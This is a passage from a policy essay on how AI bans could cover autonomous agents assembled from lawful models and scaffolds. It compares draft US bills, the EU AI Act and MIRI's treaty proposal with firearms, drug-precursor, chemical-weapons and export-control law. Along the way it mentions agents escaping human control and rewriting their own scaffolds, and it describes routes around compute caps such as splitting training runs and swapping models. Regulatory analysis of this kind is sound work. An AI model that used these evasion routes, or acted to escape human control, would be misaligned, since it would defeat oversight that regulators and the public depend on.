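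This comes close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it has two advantages for the assembly problem. The agent only has to "match" people, not outperform them. And because the definition is about what AI lets other software do, a model that isn't autonomous by itself still meets the autonomy condition if adding a scaffold makes an autonomous agent possible. The hobbyist's agent would easily meet two of the three conditions, and the dispute would be whether its ability to rewrite its own scaffold could plausibly defeat human control.

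But the bill doesn't ban AI that meets this definition. It uses the definition to describe what the government should study. The bill's duties apply to "advanced" systems, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the hobbyist's three models took less than a sixth of that in total. Developers of advanced systems must submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, lists the penalty for violations as at least $1 million a day. The programme would test systems against sophisticated attempts to defeat their safeguards, help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and propose options for regulation. A later Congress could base a ban on the programme's findings.

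The EU's AI Act, the only one of the five texts that is law, also attaches its strictest rules on general-purpose AI to models. A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises each time a company releases a stronger model, and an agent as capable as the best models of 2024 would fall short of the 2026 standard. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and this threshold stays the same unless the European Commission changes it.

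The Act distinguishes models from systems in nearly the same way as Sun and colleagues. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The hobbyist's agent is therefore a system, and the Act has no category of systemic risk for systems. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and an annex tells it to consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so evidence from assembled agents could lead to a designation. The resulting duties would fall on the company that provides the model. The assembler could become a provider by retraining the model heavily enough. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission suggested a cut-off at a third of the original training computation, but adding a scaffold uses no training computation. The Act's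 rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, do apply to systems, but someone running an agent for purely personal purposes is mostly exempt from a user's duties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposes much tighter limits in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Governments would also have to ensure that every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s is monitored.

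The two limits support each other. If an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Aguirre assumes, sixteen of them running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit quickly would therefore need a cluster large enough for inspectors to track. MIRI relies on counting chips because the treaty would depend on the United States and China, which don't trust each other. The limits are low because MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and it wants to stop progress well short of that point to leave room for error.

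Better algorithms would weaken a limit of this kind, as they would weaken Aguirre's. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is the part of the treaty most likely to affect assembled agents. It could well forbid inventing a scaffold that makes existing models far more capable, but downloading and running someone else's scaffold is hard to call research.

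The rest of the treaty poses little obstacle to the hobbyist. Each of the three models took five times the permitted training, so nobody could train them once the treaty was in force, but copies already exist and the treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI. Aguirre estimates that running a GPT-4-class model at human speed takes one to ten H100s. The hobbyist's models are smaller, and with patience the hobbyist could run them one at a time on hardware below the monitored size. MIRI believed in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in capabilities or development methods could weaken it. A much better scaffold would be such an advance.

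### Bans defined by a catastrophe

The Sanders-Casar disempowerment test, the British definition and the MIRI treaty all define superintelligence partly by the disaster it could cause. The treaty defines it as AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The obvious legal objection is that the only conclusive proof that a system can destroy humanity is that it does so, after which no court would remain to enforce the ban. Developers have no test they can run to find out whether a system is banned, and officials have none to cite when ordering them to stop.

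All three of these texts refer to what a system *can* do, so the offence would be complete before any harm, just as owning a bomb is an offence before it explodes. The objection is therefore mistaken about how the texts are worded, but it has more force as a point about evidence. Police can examine a bomb and work out what it would do because people have set off many bombs, but no AI has ever overthrown a government, and experts disagree about which abilities it would need.

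The drafters seem to have expected this, since none of the three texts relies on the catastrophic definition alone. The two bills add precursor traits or skills that someone could observe much earlier. The treaty presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count operations. Either method could work for a large laboratory, but the treaty's presumption is useless against an assembled agent, because there is no training run whose operations can be counted. Banning such an agent therefore depends on the precursor rules, which also have the broadest wording.

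Some campaigners for a pause would leave catastrophe out of the definition and forbid anything more capable than today's AI. This would give a court something to compare the accused's system with. But a freeze that used today's models as its standard would miss improvements in scaffolds, the software and tools around the models, so the standard would have to be today's whole systems.

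## How does firearms law treat weapons built from lawful parts?

A gun law that covered only working guns would be easy to avoid, because a dealer could sell the parts and let the buyer assemble them. The US Congress has dealt with this problem since at least 1938, and some of its wording closely resembles the phrase "can easily be modified" in the AI bills.

### Three ways to cover an unfinished weapon

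The National Firearms Act of 1934 imposes strict rules on a few types of weapon, including machine guns, silencers and rifles with short barrels. Its definition of a machine gun, published on the US government's GovInfo site, covers more than working guns. A single part counts if its maker designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for converting another weapon into a machine gun. A clause added in 1968 also covers "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person possesses or controls them. The parts don't have to be in the same place, and the clause has no exception for parts with other uses.

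The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary guns and is less strict. It requires dealers to have a licence, keep records and run background checks, and manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. It defines a firearm as any weapon, "including a starter gun", that uses an explosive to fire a projectile or is designed to, and a conversion clause extends the definition to any weapon that "may readily be converted" to do so.

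The same Act treats the frame or receiver, which holds the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself. A 1938 law had counted every part of a gun as a firearm, but in 1968 Congress narrowed that to the frame or receiver. Buyers can now get a loose trigger, barrel, stock or magazine without a background check, but they need a receiver to build a gun.

### A kit with a lawful use and an unlawful one

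In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court had to classify a package of parts that could make more than one gun. The company made a single-shot pistol called the Contender and, briefly in 1985, a kit with a shoulder stock, a wooden fore-end and a 21-inch barrel. A buyer who attached all the kit's parts to the pistol's receiver had an ordinary rifle, which the National Firearms Act doesn't regulate. A buyer who attached the stock but left the 10-inch pistol barrel on had a short-barrelled rifle. Both conversions took a few minutes at most, but making a short-barrelled rifle without getting government approval and paying a $200 tax could lead to ten years in prison.

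The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told Thompson/Center that the pistol and kit, packed together, already counted as a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the tax on one package and sued for a refund.

The government compared the package to a bicycle that arrives in a box, but Justice David Souter, writing for three of the nine justices, pointed out that bicycle parts can only make a bicycle. He accepted that a set of parts that can make only a short-barrelled rifle already counts as one, as does a lawful gun packaged with parts whose only use is to convert it. The four dissenters agreed, so this view had seven votes. But the Contender package had an obvious use for people who wanted both a pistol and a full-length rifle, and Souter found the statute ambiguous about such a package. Because the statute carried criminal penalties, he applied the rule of lenity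 and resolved the ambiguity in the company's favour.

Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas cast the other two votes for the company on a simpler ground. Congress had mentioned combinations of parts when it defined machine guns, silencers and destructive devices, but not when it defined rifles. They concluded that the law did not clearly cover loose rifle parts, whatever their uses.

Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Souter's test left a large loophole, because a seller could escape the law by adding a part that gave the kit a lawful use. Congress can close that loophole with a clause like the one for machine guns, which Souter acknowledged was broader.

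The registration rules for short-barrelled rifles may not last. Congress repealed the tax on these rifles, though not the tax on machine guns, and a federal judge in Texas held in August 2026 that the rules for the rifles could therefore no longer rest on the power to tax. Stephen Halbrook, who argued the case for Thompson/Center, discusses the ruling in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* (2026).

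### Kits for building a pistol at home

In 1968, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that, and companies began to sell nearly complete guns as kits. Many sellers argued that a kit is not a firearm, so they sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. Police call the guns built from these kits "ghost guns" because they are hard to trace.

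A 2022 ATF rule treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily complete it, and applies the same test to unfinished frames and receivers. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule, and the lower courts held that no kit could be a firearm. The Supreme Court reversed them 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relies on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. The statute requires a "weapon". Gorsuch reasoned that people often call a manufactured thing by its name before it is finished, as long as its purpose is obvious, just as someone who has just bought a flat-packed table from IKEA will say they bought a table.

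The weapon must also be readily convertible. Gorsuch based this standard on the statute's mention of starter guns, which normally fire blanks. An unskilled person can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill to assemble, so it also qualifies. Polymer80's unfinished frame qualifies as well, because it needs only a few minutes of trimming and drilling.

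The decision leaves harder cases open. The challengers had argued that the statute never covers kits, so one covered kit was enough to defeat their argument. Gorsuch accepted that some kits would be too incomplete, or too hard to assemble, to be covered. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought it unclear where the line falls. He expected the knowledge requirement for most of the offences to protect people who broke the law unknowingly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less worried because a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for a decision.

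In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found the line too unclear to enforce. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026), ATF weighs eight factors to decide whether someone can "readily" complete an item: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, scope, feasibility and the availability of parts. The list isn't exhaustive, and the rule sets no threshold. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* quotes O'Connor's conclusion that the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition". The order protects only the company Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and covers only four products.

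O'Connor also held that the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms. The Fifth Circuit extended that right to the sale of guns in *United States v. Deare* in November 2026. An AI developer could not rely on either holding. But O'Connor's vagueness ruling rests on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which isn't limited to guns. A statute that banned any system that "can easily be modified" into a forbidden one, without further explanation, would give people even less guidance than ATF's eight factors.

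### Did the 2022 rule reduce the number of untraceable guns?

Police can ask ATF to trace guns they recover. ATF publishes the total number of trace requests, and WITF's *6 major takeaways from the ATF's first report in 20 years* (2023) gives the agency's counts of suspected ghost guns for 2017 and 2021. Weingarten's *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (2025) reports that they made up 5.4% of traces in 2023, which implies about 28,000 guns.

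| Year | Trace requests | Suspected ghost guns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 337,903 | 1,629 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 460,024 | 19,273 | 4.2% |
| 2023 | 515,121 | about 28,000 | 5.4% |

The count rose almost twelvefold in the four years to 2021 and by a little under half in the next two. The rule may have contributed to the slowdown, but these figures aren't enough to show that it did. Guns built from kits sold before 2022 can turn up at crime scenes years later. The rule's legal status was also uncertain, because a district court vacated it in 2023 and the Supreme Court upheld it only in 2025. In early 2023, police forces were only beginning to train officers to recognise and report ghost guns, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

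The count also combines guns made in different ways. ASIS International's *ATF Analysis Firearms Trafficking* quotes ATF's finding that the first of these guns police recovered were typically pistols built from kits. If some builders have since moved to 3D printers, the total could keep rising even if the rule ended the trade in unregulated kits.

Both sides of the gun debate cite the same total of 92,702 ghost guns traced from 2017 to 2023. The Smoking Gun's *New ATF data shows surge in ghost guns, switches and silencers* presents it as part of a surge, while Weingarten points out that it is only 3.2% of all traces. Police trace only guns they have recovered, so neither figure measures how many ghost guns exist. But the figures show how quickly criminals took to these guns once kits were easy to buy and assemble.

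### Could the model be the receiver?

A receiver is a good part to regulate because nearly every gun needs one, each gun uses only one, and it has no use outside a gun. If AI law singled out one component in the same way, the obvious candidate would be the model's weights. A scaffold can't do anything without a model, and few organisations can afford to train a strong one, so a regulator would have few manufacturers to license.

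The scaffold would be a poor choice because a competent programmer can write a simple one in a day, and in Liu and Han's coding tests the simplest scaffold worked about as well as the elaborate ones.

But weights differ from receivers in two important ways. Unlike a receiver, which makes one gun, a downloaded model can run in any number of agents. An assembled agent also may not depend on any particular model. If a regulator withdrew one of the three models in the hobbyist's agent, the hobbyist could probably replace it with a similar one.

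The Gun Control Act also regulates receivers without banning them. Because the Act covers the receivers of both hunting rifles and handguns, officials don't have to predict what a buyer will build. An equivalent AI law would require a license to distribute any model strong enough to become the forbidden agent inside a good scaffold, even to people who only want a chatbot. Aguirre's cap on training computation is closer to banning the largest receivers and leaving all the smaller ones unregulated.

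### When every part has an ordinary use

The parts clause for machine guns can apply regardless of the parts' other uses because few people own a complete set by accident. An AI law could ban possession of any combination of models and software from which someone could assemble a forbidden agent. Like the conversion clause in the Sanders-Casar summary, such a ban could cover the hobbyist's files before anyone connected them. But it would also cover a programmer who had the same models for other work, since almost every programmer has the software to build a loop. The hobbyist could also escape the ban by deleting the scaffold and downloading it again when needed, unless "control" included files that anyone can download.

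Souter's test would protect the hobbyist as well as the programmer. The same files can make a chatbot, a coding assistant that needs approval for every command, or the prohibited agent, so they resemble the Contender package much more than the boxed bicycle. White worried that sellers would add a part to give a kit a lawful use, but AI components already have lawful uses.

Gorsuch's approach is better suited to finished products. A company that sold three models and a scaffold as a ready-made replacement for office staff, with the approval prompts turned off, would be in much the same position as Polymer80. Three general-purpose models from three different developers have no such obvious purpose.

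In gun law, the word "weapon" excludes many things that would otherwise pass the conversion test. Gorsuch noted that the Act does not cover industrial tools, even ones that use an explosive to fire a projectile. The term "AI system" does not narrow an AI ban this way, because a harmless chatbot is also an AI system. The ban's scope would therefore depend mostly on how easily a system can be converted, and installing a scaffold can take minutes. Conversion is also getting easier, since a coding agent can now write and configure a scaffold for someone who can't program.

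A legislature could still borrow narrower ideas from gun law. The federal definition of a silencer covers a combination of parts only if someone designed and intended them for assembling one. A similar clause for AI could cover a hobbyist who set up three models to pass work to each other unsupervised, but not someone who merely had the same files. Prosecutors would need evidence of intent, such as settings or messages, and stated intentions can be misleading. Thompson/Center carved into its rifle stock a warning that federal law prohibited using it with a short barrel. Scalia treated the warning as evidence of the company's intent, but Souter thought it would be credulous to let a manufacturer escape liability that way. A model licence that forbids autonomous use would raise the same question.

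The reference to starter guns is also worth copying, because it gave the Supreme Court a concrete standard for "readily". An AI law could name a published scaffold and cover any model that becomes a forbidden agent in that scaffold. Developers could then test a model before releasing it. Testing combinations of models would be much harder, since even a library of a thousand models contains about 166 million sets of three.

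## What happened when governments controlled drug and chemical-weapon precursors?

The chemicals used to make illegal drugs and poison gas are also used to make cold medicines, plastics and perfumes. This makes them more like AI models than gun parts are, since most gun parts are useful only in guns. Governments have restricted these precursors for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

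### Lists, thresholds and knowledge

The UN drug convention of 1988 set the international pattern. It has two tables of chemicals that illegal drug makers often use. Member countries must monitor trade in these chemicals and have companies report suspicious orders, and a country can ask for advance notice of shipments of chemicals in the stricter table. Supplying a listed chemical is a crime if the supplier knows it will be used to make illegal drugs. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts, assesses candidates for the tables. Under the convention, the board must consider how easily drug makers could switch to other substances, so the drafters evidently expected substitution.

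The United States has two lists of its own. Companies that deal in List I chemicals must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and report unusual orders. Some duties apply only above a threshold quantity. A shopper can buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, per day. A Federal Register notice also sets national limits on how much ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and phenylpropanolamine companies may make or import in 2026, based on the country's estimated medical, scientific and industrial needs.

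Someone who possesses or distributes a List I chemical faces up to 20 years in prison if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that it will be used to make a controlled drug. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone made the drug. Splitting an order into amounts too small to report, to avoid the record-keeping rules, is a separate offence. An AI law could include a similar offence for splitting up training runs, covering the same conduct as the circumvention wording in the Sanders-Casar summary.

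### How quickly did methamphetamine makers adapt?

A small laboratory can make methamphetamine, but it needs ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which take a complex, large-scale industrial process to make. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) point out in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that production of these precursors is therefore concentrated, which gives governments an obvious place to intervene.

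In mid-1995, the US government clamped down on suppliers whose products were reaching illegal laboratories. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied what happened next in California. According to *Drug Market Crackdowns* (Porreca, 2024), the study compared monthly county data from before and after August 1995, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for yearly and seasonal patterns.

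The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines and felony methamphetamine arrests each fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

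The shortage hit every county at once, so the study had no unaffected county for comparison. But hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana stayed about the same, which makes a general change in hospitals or drug use an unlikely explanation for the results.

Congress kept tightening the rules, and each time the producers moved to a source that the law had left open. Dobkin and colleagues trace the sequence:

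| Law | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Tablets and other processed forms |
| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets | Medicines that combine ephedrine with other ingredients, and pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1996 | Sales of more than 24 grams | Blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales of more than 9 grams | Blister packs |
| 2004–2006 (state laws, then a federal one) | Retail sales of cold medicines | Methamphetamine from abroad |

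The last of these laws made shoppers show identification and pharmacies lock the medicines away. Dobkin and colleagues estimated the effect from the different dates on which 35 states acted. The number of laboratories fell by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but the price did not rise and consumption did not fall.

A 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, cites an estimate that precursor controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Users then turned to Mexican supplies, which cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect that the controls would otherwise have had on prices. When ephedrine became scarce in Mexico, according to the Department of Justice, producers there increasingly switched to a method that starts from phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) and needs no ephedrine.

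### Why did some controls last longer?

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies good enough to include in their review, covering 37 interventions. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Most of the ineffective ones restricted chemicals that drug makers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left another source available.

Controls on methamphetamine ingredients typically had effects for between four months and two years. The effects of controls on cocaine and heroin ingredients lasted longer, probably because producers of those drugs have fewer substitute chemicals and can't move their operations as easily. In 2006, the United States restricted sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine. The share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year then fell by 32% and showed little or no sign of recovery over several years. That is a surprisingly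 large effect for one rule. Giommoni and colleagues want researchers to look for the same drop in other countries that get their cocaine from South America before anyone relies on this result.

AI models seem more like the ingredients of methamphetamine than those of cocaine, because a hobbyist can swap one open-weight model for another of similar ability, much as a methamphetamine producer can change recipes.

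A short disruption can still be worthwhile. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that the early controls were probably cost-effective before producers adjusted. Every month of scarcity kept some people out of hospital. Whether a temporary AI control would be worth imposing depends on the danger. If a single forbidden agent could do irreparable harm, as many supporters of a ban fear, reducing the number of such agents by a third would be a poor result. If the danger grows with the number of agents, or if governments need time to prepare, an eighteen-month reduction might be valuable.

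### The lists keep growing

Chemists have since learned to evade the lists by creating "designer precursors", which drug makers can easily convert into controlled chemicals such as P2P. These designer precursors often have no lawful use. The INCB (2025) reports that in 2024 the UN's drug commission followed its advice and put 18 more precursors under international control, two for fentanyl and 16 for amphetamine-type drugs.

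The INCB also keeps a watch list of chemicals that no treaty controls yet. Some entries are broad enough to cover common derivatives and related substances that drug makers can convert into a controlled precursor. The latest additions include ingredients for nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids structurally unrelated to fentanyl.

Updating a list takes time. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) assessed nine more precursors in 2025, and controls on them began to apply on 18 September 2026. Industry had a four-month transition period to adapt (EUDA, 2026), and so did anyone making illegal drugs from the same chemicals. Scaffolds change much faster than that, so an agency that listed dangerous scaffolds by name would always be behind.

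Some evidence from fentanyl, which no study in the Giommoni review covers, is more encouraging. PsyPost's *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* describes a fall in deaths that coincided with tighter Chinese controls after a summit in November 2023. China removed online advertisements for precursors, shut down marketplaces and warned chemical companies, and the DEA later described Chinese suppliers as wary of selling abroad. The timing doesn't prove that these steps caused the fall, but the steps did put pressure on suppliers, which may matter more than adding chemicals to a control list.

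### Similar drugs and whole classes

Legislators have also tried to write definitions that cover substitutes before anyone invents them. The US Analogue Act of 1986 treats an unlisted drug as a banned one if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a listed drug. Prosecutors have accepted that they must show similarity in both chemical structure and effect on the nervous system, though they can meet the effect requirement by showing that the seller intended or advertised a similar effect.

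Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with cocaine-like effects. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labeled them as not for human consumption. A jury convicted him after the judge told it, in effect, that it could do so even if he didn't know the drugs were illegal or what made them so. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. The government must prove that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know it was illegal.

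McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague without a stricter test of knowledge. The Court replied that the statute's wording was clear, and that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness in any case, because it narrows the ban and limits prosecutors' discretion. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough to convict. To make the point, Roberts asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

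A similar AI law could ban any system substantially similar to a listed one, but a legislature would first need a forbidden agent to list. Comparing structure would be little help because the forbidden agent and an ordinary coding assistant can have the same structure, so the whole case would depend on similar performance. The rule requiring knowledge of the relevant facts would transfer more easily. A hobbyist who had watched the agent do expert work unsupervised for a week would know those facts, but might not have known them on the first evening, before anyone had seen what the assembled system could do.

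For fentanyl, legislators wanted more certainty than "substantially similar" offers. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) permanently bans a whole class of substances. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that temporary controls on the class had been in place since February 2018. A substance belongs to the class if its molecule differs from fentanyl's in one or more of five specified ways. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

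A chemist can apply this definition by looking at a substance's structure, without testing what it does. But the class can include substances that are harmless or even medically useful, so Congress made some research easier. For example, scientists with the right registration and government funding can start work 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. A registered researcher whose substance becomes illegal partway through a project may continue while applying for permission. An exception in the Sanders-Casar bill for developers removing a "precursor characteristic" could work the same way.

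Structural definitions have limits even in chemistry. Nitazenes are also powerful opioids, but the class doesn't include them because none of the five changes turns fentanyl into a nitazene. A structural definition would work even worse for AI. A law could, for instance, cover any language model in a loop that can run commands without a person's approval. People could tell fairly easily whether they were breaking such a law, but it would ban many ordinary coding tools. An agent's structure is also a poor guide to its ability, which in Liu and Han's tests depended mostly on the model.

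### Weapons in separate pieces

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. The definition published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, includes toxic chemicals and their precursors except those intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. For example, a research laboratory may be able to justify holding a small bottle of a dangerous chemical, but it would struggle to justify several tonnes.

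The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists too, but only to tell inspectors what to check. Its definition covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it for a weapon. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

The definition also covers the parts of a weapon "together or separately". The chemical counts on its own, and so does an empty shell designed specifically to release it, so a country can't escape the ban by storing them separately. The treaty also specifically addresses binary weapons, such as the US Army's M687 artillery shell. The shell carried two liquids in separate canisters, and the liquids mixed in flight to form the nerve agent sarin. One was mainly an ordinary alcohol, and the other was a specialised compound with few other uses. The treaty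 defines the "key component" as the precursor that does most to determine how toxic the product is and that reacts rapidly with the others.

An AI law could also regulate a key component. In the hobbyist's agent, the natural choice would be the strongest model, because the base model seems to set the upper limit on what an agent can do. The scaffold would correspond to the ordinary alcohol. But people have thousands of reasons to keep a strong language model at home, and they had almost none to keep the M687's specialised liquid there.

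The Convention has had success with states. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. It has worked less well for chemicals in everyday use. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, nearly five years after Syria joined. Water companies worldwide use chlorine, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a tank what its owner plans to do with it. US prosecutors also stretched the definition of a chemical weapon to cover chemicals used in a personal feud, in *Bond v. United States*.

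### Are chips a better counterpart than models?

A methamphetamine laboratory uses up its ephedrine and has to buy more, so each order gives a seller another chance to refuse or report it. Ephedrine is also a physical substance that police can seize, and it comes from a small number of factories. None of this is true of a model that someone has already downloaded. The 1995 action caused a shortage because producers ran out of ephedrine, but using a model doesn't deplete its weights, so the model keeps working after the supplier is cut off.

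Advanced computer chips have more in common with ephedrine, because few companies make them and they are easy to count. A government could borrow most of the precursor rules, including registration for dealers, reports of unusual orders, thresholds, and an offence of splitting orders to stay below them. But chips last for years, so stopping new sales would leave existing ones running. And a chip that can run a forbidden agent can also run a weather forecast, so a seller learns little about the buyer's purpose from an order.

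Chip controls would also miss small users. The monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty would cover a system as large as NVIDIA's Olympiad solver, but not one as small as the hobbyist's. The limits on cold medicine had the opposite weakness, because they closed small laboratories but did not stop large producers. Better algorithms would weaken chip controls, as the P2P method weakened ephedrine controls, because people would need fewer chips for the same ability.

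### What if nobody means any harm?

The Convention's purpose test suits the danger from people who want to poison others. The hobbyist wants help with office work, which almost any list of purposes would permit. Yet supporters of a ban fear that a sufficiently capable agent could escape human control whatever its owner wanted. A law that exempted peaceful purposes would exempt the people most likely to cause such an accident.

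The condition about types and quantities is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the owner says. An AI law could require that an agent's permissions and running time be consistent with its task. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to rewrite its own scaffold or run for a month without review. This requirement would limit autonomy, which comes mostly from the scaffold and its settings. It would do little to limit generality, because a model used only to sort invoices may also be able to answer questions about law and chemistry.

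Drug law takes another approach, defining the offence by the product instead of the harm. A supplier who sells ephedrine to a methamphetamine laboratory is guilty if they know what the laboratory makes, even if they sincerely believe that methamphetamine is harmless. Similarly, an AI law could punish anyone who knowingly assembles a highly autonomous, general and capable agent, whatever their purpose. But methamphetamine is a particular molecule, which a police laboratory can identify in an afternoon. For the AI offence, a prosecutor would have to prove both that the agent had all three properties and that the accused knew it did.

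## How have export controls dealt with computers and software that can be combined?

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons designers by requiring a licence to export any machine above a certain speed. Foreign buyers could link slower machines, which needed no licence, into clusters that ran faster than the limit. Joining capped models into an agent poses much the same problem.

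### Speed limits on single machines

The Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's design. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and Libya were practically impossible. Most of the argument was about "tier 3", a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the changes, of which these are the main ones:

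| Year | Highest speed without a licence (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others | Tier 3 |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others | Tier 3 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, largely because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Officials set it at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office PCs would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

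The government had commissioned a study to give these choices a firmer basis. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) reasoned that a speed limit makes sense only if some important military problem requires a fast computer, a country of concern has the skill to work on that problem, and governments can control the computers that can solve it.

These conditions give the limit a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the fastest machines that governments can't stop from spreading, because factories make them in large numbers and many dealers sell them. The ceiling is the lowest speed that important military applications need. Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. They found one group of military applications starting at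 about 7,000 MTOPS and another at 10,000, so they were forecasting that the floor would pass the first group by 1997 and the second by the end of the decade.

The same reasoning applies to a cap on training. The floor is the capability of the best agent that people can assemble from models already in circulation, and the ceiling is the capability of the weakest agent that the law wants to prevent. If the floor is above the ceiling, people can already assemble an agent that the law wants to prevent, so a cap on new models comes too late to prevent it.

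### How clusters beat the limit

Goodman and colleagues gave little attention to networks of computers, but warned that these were hard to control and recommended a separate study. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

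*Export Controls*, a December 2000 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, called the system "ineffective" because engineers had already built clusters of freely available machines that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

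However, a cluster performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers, and it was harder to run than to build. Some problems don't divide into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time, just as the Minecraft tasks in Kim's experiments didn't divide well among agents. GAO also warned against rating a cluster by multiplying the speed of one machine by the number of machines, because the total leaves out the time they spend exchanging results. A regulator who rated an assembled agent by adding up the capabilities of its models would make a similar mistake.

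GAO collected several ideas for repairing the system, and most have a counterpart in AI law:

- **Rate a machine by its potential.** A computer sold with one processor and three empty slots would count as a four-processor machine. This is close to a conversion clause, but critics replied that buyers could still link separate computers after delivery.
- **Control the connecting equipment.** Many countries already made it, and it was cheap.
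- **Control the software.** Anyone could download the Linux operating system, and some cluster software was free too.
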